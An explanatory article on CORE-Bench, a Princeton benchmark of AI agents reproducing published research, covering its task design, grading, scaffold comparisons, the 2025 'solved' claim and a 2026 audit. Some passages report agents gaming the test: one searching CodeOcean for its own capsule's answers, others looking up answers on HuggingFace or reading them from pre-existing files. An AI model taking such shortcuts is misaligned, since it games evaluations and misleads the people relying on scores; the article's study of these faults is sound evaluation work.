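# CORE-Bench: a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research

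## What does CORE-Bench ask an agent to do, and how is the answer marked?

CORE-Bench (Computational Reproducibility Agent Benchmark) tests whether AI systems can rerun the computer analysis behind a published scientific paper and reproduce its results. Five researchers at Princeton University, Zachary Siegel, Sayash Kapoor, Nitya Nadgir, Benedikt Stroebl and Arvind Narayanan, released it in September 2024. In each task, the system gets a paper's code and data and a few questions about the numbers and figures the code produces. The best system solved about a fifth of the tasks at the hardest level in 2024, and the team declared that level solved in December 2025.

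CORE-Bench tests agents. An agent is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it run commands, read files and act over many steps. The scaffold includes the prompts, the tools and the loop that feeds each result back to the model. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, since the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

### Reproducing a result and replicating it

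*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines computational reproducibility as the ability to get a study's results again using the data and code that its authors provide. Replication takes more work because it means testing the finding again with new data or a new study. For example, a psychologist can computationally reproduce an experiment's results by running the original script on the original data and checking whether the same table comes out, but needs to recruit new participants to replicate the experiment.

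One paper in the benchmark is itself a replication of a 2002 study on self-esteem and threats to relationships. The researchers had to run the study again, but the agent only has to rerun their R script and read two axis labels off the plots.

A result can be reproducible and still be false, because a script with a mistake in it gives the same wrong number every time. Large assessments of research therefore report whether a result reproduces separately from whether it is true. The SCORE programme, in which 865 researchers examined work in the social and behavioural sciences, treated reproducibility, robustness (whether a result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data) and replicability as different questions, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

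### Why test something so modest?

Rerunning a study's code on its own data often fails to reproduce the results, and even the better fields have this problem. Siegel and colleagues collected surveys from 15 fields in which other researchers had tried to reproduce results using the available code and data. In finance, 484 of 1,008 results did not reproduce. In one psychology survey, 15 of 36 failed, as did 3 of 17 in a medical survey. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some surveys count papers and others count individual results.

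The causes are mostly mundane. Authors do not record which versions of the software libraries they used, an old library will not run on a new machine, or the code was written for a different operating system. Some analyses also involve randomness, so their results vary slightly from run to run.

For machine learning, Siegel and colleagues reviewed reports from a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce papers from leading venues. Code and data were fully available for 28 of the papers, and 18 of those reproduced completely. In six cases, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the original authors. The team applied a fairly strict standard. It accepted small numerical deviations but classed one paper as a failure because its best accuracy score came out significantly different, even though the reproduction supported its hypothesis.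 Many of the 18 successes required repairs to faulty or outdated code.

The other motive was the talk in 2024 of automating science. A month before CORE-Bench appeared, Sakana AI had released an "AI Scientist", which it presented as the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery. The Princeton team objected in its launch post on AI as Normal Technology, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, that the system did not check whether its ideas were new, and that Sakana had not arranged for people to review the papers it generated. The team proposed to measure whether an agent can reproduce existing research, which is narrower and easier to verify. New research usually starts from old research, if only because a new method has to be compared with an existing one, so an agent should be able to reproduce existing work before it attempts something new.

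That argument makes a low score more informative than a high one. An agent that cannot get existing code to run is unlikely to build much on it, but running the code does not show that an agent can choose a research question or design an experiment. Siegel and colleagues also had more immediate uses in mind that do not depend on any view about automated scientists. Authors could use agents to check their own work before publication, and journal editors could use them to check submissions.

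### From 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

Anyone who builds such a test has to know the right answer to every question. The CORE-Bench team estimated that checking whether a single paper reproduces can take a few hours, and judged it impractical to do this for about a hundred papers from different fields.

CORE-Bench uses capsules from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit them. A capsule packages a paper's code and data with the software environment needed to run them. Because the environment came ready-made, the team could obtain the correct output with little effort. They then withheld the environment from the agent, which made the test hard.

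Siegel and colleagues applied ten criteria to the 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean. A capsule had to accompany a publicly accessible paper in computer science, medical science or social science. Its code had to be in Python or R, and it needed a README, a text file explaining how to use the capsule. It had to take up less than 10 gigabytes, run from a command that the team could describe in about one line of English, and finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware. The output needed clear labels so that a question could refer to a particular table or figure. The results had to be reproducible on the team's own machines and vary little from run to run. The team rejected one capsule that printed a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

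Ninety papers passed: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. Computer science has the most because CodeOcean had 1,259 capsules from that field in the two languages, compared with 270 from social science and 128 from medicine.

CORE-Bench includes only papers that reproduce, so an agent never has to conclude that one does not. Siegel and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring whether an agent can get the code's output, not whether the numbers printed in the paper are right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) still lists the bias towards reproducible work as a major limitation of the benchmark.

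The team put 45 papers in a training set, which developers can study while they build an agent, and kept 45 for the test. The test questions and answers are online in encrypted form, and the password is in the benchmark's public code repository. Encryption presumably keeps them out of the web text that companies use to train new models, while still letting anyone run the test.

To write the questions, the team ran each capsule, looked through the results folder and picked values for the agent to report. Each paper has one to eight questions, for a total of 181. Each of the 90 papers appears at three levels of difficulty with the same questions, which makes 270 tasks.

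### One paper at three levels

In one of the training papers, from 2021, Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined whether articles in the journal *Psychological Science* reproduce. Their manuscript is a file that mixes prose with R code, and running it computes the statistics and produces the finished paper.

The agent must answer four questions about the paper. Three are about a table in the text that shows how many articles fell into each outcome category after Hardwicke's team contacted the original authors. For the fourth, the agent must read from a figure the proportion of articles whose values were fully reproducible after that contact. Questions on other papers also rely on either text or figures. One is about a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth round of training, which the program prints as text. Another is about the correlation between humidity and gas readings in a plot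 of kitchen air in autumn.

At the **easy** level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run, including the finished document, and runs none of the paper's code. It has to find the right table and figure among the files and read them correctly, which takes some ability to interpret images. An earlier version of the project page, Princeton University's *CORE*, uses the more descriptive name "CORE-Retrieve" for this level.

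At **Medium**, the agent gets a Dockerfile and written instructions instead of the output. A Dockerfile is a recipe that the program Docker uses to build a sealed environment with the right operating system, language version and libraries. The instructions usually amount to a single Docker command, according to Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a UK government reimplementation of the test. After running the command, the agent is in the same position as at Easy. Siegel and colleagues expected an agent proficient with a command line to find the two levels about equally hard.

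The **Hard** level also removes the Dockerfile, leaving the agent with the README, the code and the data, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team. The task prompt for Hardwicke's paper tells the agent to run the manuscript file and render it as a web page. The agent must work out which R packages the file loads, install compatible versions and resolve any errors before it can look for the table and the figure.

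Installing software is a larger part of this task than it may seem. The code in one capsule imports a component from version 0.6 of a network-simulation package. The capsule didn't list the required versions, and an agent that installed the package in the ordinary way got version 0.14.4, which lacks the component. Using the Dockerfile would have avoided the problem. Siegel and colleagues note that such a case can be hard for a human too, and they consider Hard the level closest to reproducing a paper in the real world. It is still slightly easier than the real world, because the prompt specifies which file to run.

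### How the marking works

The agent writes each question and its answer into a file. A program then compares the answers with results that the team obtained by running every capsule three times by hand. According to Inspect Evals, an agent originally lost the mark for a correct answer if it left out the final full stop when copying the question, but the UK version ignores such slips.

An agent solves a task only if it gets every answer right, and its accuracy is the share of tasks it solves. For example, for one paper in the training set, on detecting an irregular heartbeat, the agent must report eight numbers, and it fails the task if it gets only seven right.

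The all-or-nothing rule is meant to stop agents from passing by guessing. An agent could guess that the horizontal axis of a plot is labelled "Seconds", so the team aimed to give every task at least one question that is hard to guess, such as one with an open-ended number as its answer. The training set does not fully meet this aim, since the only question on one medical-imaging paper is which type of image has the most noise, and an agent could guess the right label.

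Numbers that change from run to run need some tolerance. If a program trains a model from a random starting point, an agent can do everything correctly and still get a figure that matches none of the three manual runs. Siegel and colleagues therefore accept any value inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. The standard formula is

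mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is their sample standard deviation, which measures how much their results vary. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is large when there are few runs. For three runs it is 4.303. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the new run, and the 1/n accounts for the error in estimating the true average from only three runs.

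Suppose the manual runs gave accuracies of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.82 and s is 0.02, so the margin is 4.303 × 0.02 × 1.155, or about 0.10, and the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.92. An agent gets the mark for reporting 0.75, even though no manual run was that low, but not for reporting 0.70. The more familiar confidence interval, which estimates where the average lies, would run only from 0.77 to 0.87. It would reject many valid reruns, because an agent's answer comes from a single new run, which varies more than an average.

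With only three runs, the interval can be oddly wide. For one paper in the training set, on spotting fake social media accounts, the manual runs gave scores of 0.947, 0.957 and 0.992 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. The formula gives an interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.08, so any score from about 0.85 up would pass.

This leniency affects few marks, since only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the other 164, the three runs give the same answer, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The agent must then match the number exactly. This requirement later caused some correct answers to fail over tiny rounding differences, as the team acknowledged in its December 2025 announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

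### Running 270 tasks at once

Siegel and colleagues allowed an agent two hours per task. At that limit, running 270 tasks one after another would take 540 hours, or more than 20 days. They wrote an evaluation harness, the program that administers the test, to run the tasks at the same time on rented cloud computers. One manager machine creates a separate virtual machine for each task and copies the capsule and the agent onto it. When the agent finishes, the manager downloads its answers, deletes the virtual machine and marks the answers. A full evaluation took a little over two hours.

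Running each task on its own fresh machine saves time and also keeps one task from affecting the next, since an agent at the Hard level can install, overwrite or delete anything. The machines are identical, so every agent gets the same hardware. Marking happens on the manager, where agents have no opportunity to tamper with it.

Despite the isolation, agents had internet access, which they need to download software. During the 2024 runs, the agent stuck on the network-simulation package searched for its own capsule on CodeOcean and looked up how to create an account there. It got no further because the site requires JavaScript, which the agent's browsing tool could not run. The team blocked CodeOcean's address in the version of the harness they released.

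## How well did agents score, and how much depended on the scaffold?

In the original 2024 tests, Siegel and colleagues tried two scaffolds: AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent they made few changes to beyond adding a tool for asking questions about images, and CORE-Agent, their adaptation of AutoGPT to the benchmark. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, AutoGPT solved 3 of the 45 Hard tasks in the test set, or 6.7%, while CORE-Agent solved 21.5%, averaged over three runs. CORE-Agent solved 60.0% of the tasks at Easy and 57.8% at Medium.

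### What a few days of work added

Turning AutoGPT into CORE-Agent took a few days, and the team spent most of that time reading records of AutoGPT's failures. AutoGPT sometimes never wrote the answer file, or wrote it with the wrong entries, so the team added an automatic check. The other main changes were hints in the prompt to convert PDFs to plain text and to list all the output files before picking an image to examine. At the Hard level, the prompt also included a hint to work out which packages the code needed and install them before running anything. AutoGPT had been installing packages as errors came up.

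The weaker model gained more from these adjustments. At the Easy level, GPT-4o's score rose from 35.6% to 60.0%, while that of the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini rose from 8.9% to 44.4%. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need fewer such adjustments.

On Hard tasks, CORE-Agent often got stuck on conflicts between software versions and repeatedly tried to install the same library. It also had trouble finding the right result after running the code, and when a program produced several figures, it often took its answer from the wrong one. Even at the Easy level, where the code's output was provided, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures.

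Papers with R code were harder than papers with Python code. Many of the R capsules generate a complete manuscript as a PDF, which the agent has to read, and R packages can take much longer to install.

Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped little. On the Hard tasks of the training set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 31%, and GPT-4o-mini's did not change. In the main tests, which used the $4 limit, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o spent an average of $0.54 on the tasks it solved and $2.59 on those it failed. When it succeeded, it usually did so quickly, and the extra money mostly paid for more attempts at problems it could not solve.

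### Many models in the same scaffold

A score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so a fair comparison of models has to run them all in the same scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked at earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the paper's chosen models with the same scaffold.

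Their own leaderboard, HAL, was meant to fill that gap. They ran the models on the same tasks in the same scaffolds and published each run's total cost next to its accuracy. The paper covers 21,730 task attempts, which cost about $40,000. For CORE-Bench Hard, they used a version of CORE-Agent built on smolagents, a HuggingFace software library that made it easy to swap models. They also tried a generalist scaffold with no instructions specific to CORE-Bench.

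Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best with CORE-Agent, solving 51.1% of the tasks for a total of $412. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 26.7% for $32, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 solved 20.0% for $13. DeepSeek's score, a year after the benchmark came out, roughly matched the best result of 2024. The cost per solved task was about $17.90 for Opus 4.1 (23 tasks), $2.60 for GPT-5 (12 tasks) and $1.40 for DeepSeek (9 tasks).

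These costs are probably overestimates, because HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, does not include caching discounts. Many companies charge less for text they have just processed, and an agent sends much the same text to the model at every step.

Differences in accuracy between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard also mean very little. Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents only once, because repeated runs cost too much. With 45 tasks, each task is worth 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 51.1% runs from about 37% to 65%.

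This may explain some odd results with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. When the team set it to high, Opus 4.1's score with CORE-Agent fell from 51.1% to 42.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 35.6% to 24.4%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 17.8% to 26.7%. But the pattern extended beyond CORE-Bench. Across all nine benchmarks, more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

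CORE-Agent beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 early comparisons, but even then the better scaffold depended somewhat on the model. GPT-5, for example, did better with CORE-Agent and solved only 11.1% of the tasks with the generalist scaffold. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both at high reasoning, did better with the generalist scaffold. o4-mini solved 35.6% of the tasks with it and 26.7% with CORE-Agent.

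### From 42% to 78% with a new scaffold

In late November 2025, HAL published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, the model solved 19 of the 45 Hard tasks (42.2%), fewer than the older Opus 4.1. A few days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the team a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. With that scaffold, Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks (77.8%).

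The HAL team spent three days checking this result and reproduced the run. The score rose from 42% to 78% before anyone corrected the grading, and that rise is too large to be due to chance. The corrections later raised the score to about 95%.

Carlini also submitted runs with three other Claude models. The table compares them with CORE-Agent's results, using data from HAL's pages on *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*. Where HAL ran CORE-Agent at two reasoning settings, the table shows the better score. The two settings tied for Opus 4.5, and the cost shown is for the run without high reasoning.

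| Model | Accuracy, CORE-Agent | Accuracy, Claude Code | Cost per solved task, CORE-Agent | Cost per solved task, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | $6.70 | $3.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | $17.90 | $17.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | $4.60 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | $8.90 | $2.50 |

The lowest cost per solved task with an Opus model fell from about $17.50 with Opus 4.1 to $2.50 with its successor, Opus 4.5. Switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 within CORE-Agent halved the cost, and moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code cut it by about another 70%. For Opus 4.1, changing the scaffold made almost no difference to the cost.

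Sayash Kapoor, who leads HAL with Arvind Narayanan, offered two possible explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, but said the team was unsure. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

The first explanation fits the two 4.5 models, which gained the most, but it does not account for Sonnet 4, an earlier model that gained 13 points. But that gain amounts to six tasks in a single run, and Opus 4.1's loss amounts to four, so neither is strong evidence. The second explanation would fit what Siegel and colleagues expected in 2024, that stronger models would need less guidance, but it also implies that the guidance does harm.

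The result undermined the way HAL compared models. The team had assumed that a scaffold would work about equally well with any model, so a shared scaffold would give a fair comparison. Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold. The team was considering choosing scaffolds to suit particular models and asking outsiders to suggest good ones. Kapoor also argued that AI companies should name the scaffold they used whenever they publish a score, which most did not do.

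He also saw a commercial advantage for companies that train models, because they can train a model to work well with their own scaffold and independent developers can't. The team has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard and now measures how reliable agents are, according to Princeton University's *HAL* home page.

### Four scaffolds on the corrected tasks

Nadgir and colleagues made a better comparison in June 2026, when they tested 20 agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard with 39 tasks. They ran each of three models in CORE-Agent, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and in its developer's own scaffold (Codex CLI for OpenAI and Claude Code for Anthropic).

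| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

Reasoning settings differ somewhat between the columns. For instance, GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI but at high effort in OpenCode.

GPT-5.4 solved almost twice as many tasks in Codex CLI as in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent's instructions therefore don't hold back strong models in general. How well a particular model suits a particular scaffold seems to matter more.

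For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was 36 points on the original tasks in December 2025, but only 8 points on the corrected ones. Corrected marking probably explains part of the drop. The tasks and some settings also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap came from the scaffold.

GPT-5 solved 26.7% of the original tasks with CORE-Agent and 84.6% of the corrected tasks with Codex CLI. Both the tasks and the scaffold changed, so the scaffold alone may not explain the difference. Even so, HAL's 2025 leaderboard probably made GPT-5 look much weaker at reproducing research than it was.

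CORE-Agent had five hours for each task and could retry only once, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and could retry up to three times. This makes Opus 4.6's perfect score with CORE-Agent hard to compare with its 92.3% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The two Opus models had seven failures in Claude Code, and five were timeouts. In one of them, Opus 4.6 had already fixed a crash and computed the right number when its 45 minutes ran out. The time limits cannot explain GPT-5.4's poor result with CORE-Agent, its weaker scaffold, because CORE-Agent had more time.

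### Where the scaffolds went wrong

GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold. It also seemed to stop early in CORE-Agent, where it exchanged about 36 messages per task whether it succeeded or failed. The Codex CLI runs that solved the failed tasks took about 75 messages.

One task asks which group in a heart study has the highest median on a measure. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 missed the right script, which was one folder deeper than the model searched. It took a group name from an unrelated document and stopped after eight messages. In Codex CLI, the same model found the script, redirected its input and output to a folder it could use, and ran it.

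In another task, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

CORE-Agent also led models to read figures much more often. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it usually took the number from the code's text output or computed it directly. Answers read from figures were right 93% of the time when the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent turned to a figure after giving up on the original code. Misread figures had been a common cause of failure in 2024 too.

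When code broke, some agents found the cause and made a targeted fix, such as installing an older version of a package, while others abandoned the original code and rewrote the analysis themselves. Targeted fixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time and rewrites 68% of the time.

Rewriting code could look worse than it is if agents do it mainly on hard tasks. Nadgir and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches on only the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, and found almost the same gap, 96% for targeted fixes against 68% for rewriting. This rules out much of the effect of task difficulty, but some of the gap could still come from weaker agents rewriting more often. Agents in Codex CLI made targeted fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

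Two scaffolds can get the same score while failing in different ways. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across the models tested, failures in OpenCode were mostly timeouts, failed installations and missing answers, while more than half of failures in CORE-Agent came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity. If someone could pick the best scaffold for each task in advance, either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4 would solve all 39.

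### The same name, a different agent

Even with the same model and scaffold, a score may depend on the scaffold's version. GPT-5.1 scored 87.2% with version 0.122 of Codex CLI, which Nadgir and colleagues describe as "about 40% higher" than with the newer version 0.130.0. That would put the newer version at about 47% if they mean percentage points, or about 62% if they mean a relative difference. With the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text, apparently because an ordinary software update had made it stop sooner.

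Smaller differences can be noise. When Nadgir and colleagues varied how many helper agents GPT-5.4 could run at once in Codex CLI, its score ranged from 92.3% to 97.4%, a difference of two tasks, with no clear pattern.

Agents at this level differ more in cost than in accuracy. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 97.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less.

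## Is CORE-Bench solved, and was the test sound?

With automatic marking, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 35 of the 45 Hard tasks (77.8%). Carlini, who submitted the run, noticed that the marking program had rejected some correct answers. The HAL team checked the answers by hand, raised the score to 95.5%, and on 3 December 2025 declared CORE-Bench Hard solved. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported faults in 31 of the 45 tasks. Some faults had made agents lose marks they deserved, and others let agents answer without reproducing anything.

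### From 77.8% to 95.5%

The grading program marked several correct answers wrong because it was too strict about numbers. When the three manual runs give exactly the same value, the program accepts only that value. But computers store most decimals approximately, so two machines can do the same calculation correctly and get different last digits. An agent that reported 0.8300000001 when the answer key had 0.83 would fail the whole task.

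Other questions had more than one valid reading, and Opus 4.5 sometimes solved a task in a correct but unexpected way. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, these problems affected eight tasks, and the team marked the agent's answers to all eight as correct. The team also removed a ninth task because the link to its dataset no longer worked. The agent passed 42 of the remaining 44 tasks, and failed the other two because it could not resolve conflicts between packages or picked out the wrong result. Eight extra passes would have raised the total from 35 to 43, not 42. Kapoor's post does not explain the difference, but one of the eight tasks may already have been marked as a pass.

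The team published a hand-checked score for this agent only. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the 95.5% in brackets beside the agent's automatic score, and every other agent has only an automatic score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.2% in the same scaffold, for example, is fairly compared with Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.8%.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* used the episode as a warning about faulty marking. It reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% until an Anthropic researcher, evidently Carlini, found problems with the test, and that "fixing bugs and using a less constrained scaffold" raised the score to 95%. This combines the effects of two changes. Only about 18 of the 53 points came from the corrections, and the rest came from the new scaffold. The split would probably be different if the team had corrected the marking first, since some of CORE-Agent's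 answers may also have deserved a pass.

The person who found the errors worked for the company whose model benefited from the corrections. But the HAL team checked the corrections itself and later found more errors of the same kinds in an audit.

### What the agents' logs showed

Nadgir and colleagues audited the logs of their best agents, which record each command an agent ran and its output. They used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour described in a written rubric. They used it to check whether agents had in fact solved any tasks marked wrong, and whether they had skipped the reproduction or computed the wrong thing in any tasks marked right. For all tasks, they also checked whether the agent could have read the answer from a file that existed before any code ran. The researchers then inspected every task marked wrong and every task Docent had flagged.

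They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In seven, the marking rejected valid answers. Four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest.

Agents could take shortcuts on twenty tasks, four of which also had errors. The published examples come from CORE-Bench Hard and an early version of a companion test. In one, the agent must give the label of the blue line in a plot. The Python plotting library matplotlib uses colours in a fixed default order, so an agent can guess the label without drawing the plot. In another, the agent must give the number of methodological arguments that researchers made in defence of original studies that had failed to replicate. The capsule already contained a table with a column for this, so an agent could count the rows marked "TRUE" with one command.

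The audit counts tasks that allowed a shortcut, not how often agents took one. Opus 4.5 must have passed at least 17 of these 20 tasks in December, because it failed only two and the team removed only one. It may have reproduced the results properly in most of them.

The 95.5% score counts as solved at least one task that the audit later called unsolvable. Even if the task removed in December was one of the four unsolvable tasks, three remained among the 44, and the agent failed only two. This may have happened because the unsolvable category includes tasks whose results change from run to run, and an agent can sometimes get the expected answer on those.

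### Why three manual runs were not enough

Some of the faults came from relying on three runs to establish the right answer. One question asks which line in a plot is highest at the tenth iteration. All three manual runs gave the same label, but several capable agents were marked wrong despite making no visible mistake. The researchers ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied. Three matching runs are weak evidence that a result is fixed, because a script that gives one label 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will give the same label in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52).

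The manual runs also could not show how results vary between software environments, however many times they were repeated. One question asks for a value from a classifier's performance curve, and the answer under Python 3.12 with recent libraries differs from the answer under Python 3.6, which the original runs used. At the Hard level, the agent builds its own environment, so it can do everything the task asks and still get a different number from the original runs.

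In another case, an agent could lose the mark by running only the relevant part of the analysis. The script set its random seed, the number that determines its later "random" choices, at the beginning, so an agent that skipped that line got a different p-value.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that such faults were hard to find while agents were weak. In 2024, agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions, long before they produced an answer that the program could mark unfairly. Kapoor similarly said that when the best score was around 20%, a few wrongly rejected answers did not stand out among the genuine failures. Kapoor estimated that automatic marking worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that people were needed for the rest.

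The argument is convincing for the marking errors and the unstable results, but less convincing for the rest. A second person checking the answer key could have caught the swapped highest and lowest values, and the team could have searched each capsule for its answers before releasing the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already used Docent on logs from CORE-Bench and three other benchmarks for the HAL paper. Across the four, they found many agents taking shortcuts, such as looking up a benchmark's answers on HuggingFace.

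### Rebuilding the test

Fifteen tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts, and four of these had both, so 31 tasks were faulty. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of them and repaired the other 15 by changing or dropping a question, correcting the answer key or changing the marking. With the 14 sound tasks, that left 29. They then added 10 new tasks, chosen from 27 candidates written for a competition called AgentBeats, to make the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Medicine now has the most tasks (16), followed by computer science (13) and social science (10).

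The new marking program allows for tiny differences at the edges of the prediction interval and accepts an unrounded number when the key has a rounded one. It also accepts several answers to some questions. For example, one capsule produces three p-values that all fit the question, and any of them now earns the mark. The listed changes include no general rule for accepting a rounded answer when the key is unrounded. That was the problem in Anthropic's example, where "96.12" had been marked wrong because the key was "96.124991…". Two of the 56 failures that the researchers classified on v1.1 still came from precision or rounding.

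The researchers also let an agent pass if it ran only the part of a paper's code it needed, or wrote its own script, as long as the computation was correct. This is sensible if the aim is to get the number, but it is looser than the benchmark's definition of computational reproducibility, which involves running the original code. In the 390 runs the team compared across scaffolds, about 40 of the 334 passes came from agents that had abandoned that code and rewritten the analysis.

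Scores stayed high on the corrected test. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and five other agents solved 38 (97.4%). Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the agent behind the December announcement, solved 35 (89.7%). This is slightly below its hand-checked score of 95.5%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the agent had depended heavily on shortcuts, its score should have fallen much further once the team removed the ones it had found.

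The audit may have missed some faults. Nadgir and colleagues note that a log search finds only the behaviour someone thought to look for, and that some faults show up only in particular runs. They plan to keep correcting the test.

### Papers from other fields

Developers who work on a fixed test for long enough tend to adapt their agents to it, for instance by adjusting prompts and time limits after each failure. To check whether the high scores carry over to unfamiliar material, Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"). It has ten engineering tasks, five physics tasks, two economics tasks and two computer science tasks. One of the computer science tasks takes about 50 minutes to run, longer than the original benchmark allowed.

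The team started with 30 tasks that it had written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard. It removed 12, edited eight and added six, which left 24. After testing 12 agents, it removed five more, leaving 19. Kapoor had said in December that the team would open a private test set of different papers now that agents had passed 80%. Nadgir and colleagues do not say whether the 30 original tasks are that test set.

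All 12 agents used OpenAI models in Codex CLI. GPT-5.2 at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort solved all 19 tasks, and the lowest score was 84.2% (16 tasks). Each task is worth 5.3 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's lead over the newer GPT-5.4 at medium effort (89.5%) is only two tasks and means little.

The high scores suggest that agents can handle papers from these fields too, but the way the team removed the last five faulty tasks probably inflated the scores. The team found those tasks by examining the failures of the same 12 agents whose scores it then reported, so it was more likely to remove a faulty task that an agent failed than one that an agent passed for the wrong reason. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* criticises the benchmark for favouring projects already known to reproduce, and moving to new fields does not address this.

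### When do two scores count as the same?

Nadgir and colleagues say that accuracy is saturated on both tests, meaning that the scores of the best agents can no longer be told apart statistically. They took their criterion from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks for language models. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance, is

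SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

and the scores count as the same if s₁ − s₅ is no more than 1.96 × SE. Here n_eff stands for the effective number of tasks, which the study sets at the square root of the real number.

On v1.1, the top score (s₁) is 1, so the first term in the standard error is zero. The fifth score is 0.9744 and the effective sample size (n_eff) is √39, or about 6.2. This gives a standard error of 0.063 and a margin of 12.4 percentage points. The gap between the top and fifth scores is 2.6 points, which is within the margin, so the test counts as saturated.

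The square root makes the criterion very lenient. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the actual question counts, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny margins and hardly ever counted as saturated. That is reasonable for comparing many benchmarks, but it treats a test of 39 tasks as if it had six. If the fifth agent had solved only 25 of the 39 tasks (64%), its score would still have counted as level with a perfect one.

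The table shows what happens with the real number of tasks.

| | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 39 | 19 |
| Best score | 100% | 100% |
| Fifth-best score | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Gap | 2.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Margin with √n | 12.4 points | 28.8 points |
| Margin with n | 5.0 points | 13.8 points |

Both gaps are also within the stricter margin, so the claim does not depend on the square root. But the OOD gap is within the margin partly because the test has only 19 tasks, too few to tell whether a gap of 10.5 points is real. A gap that size could matter a great deal to someone choosing an agent.

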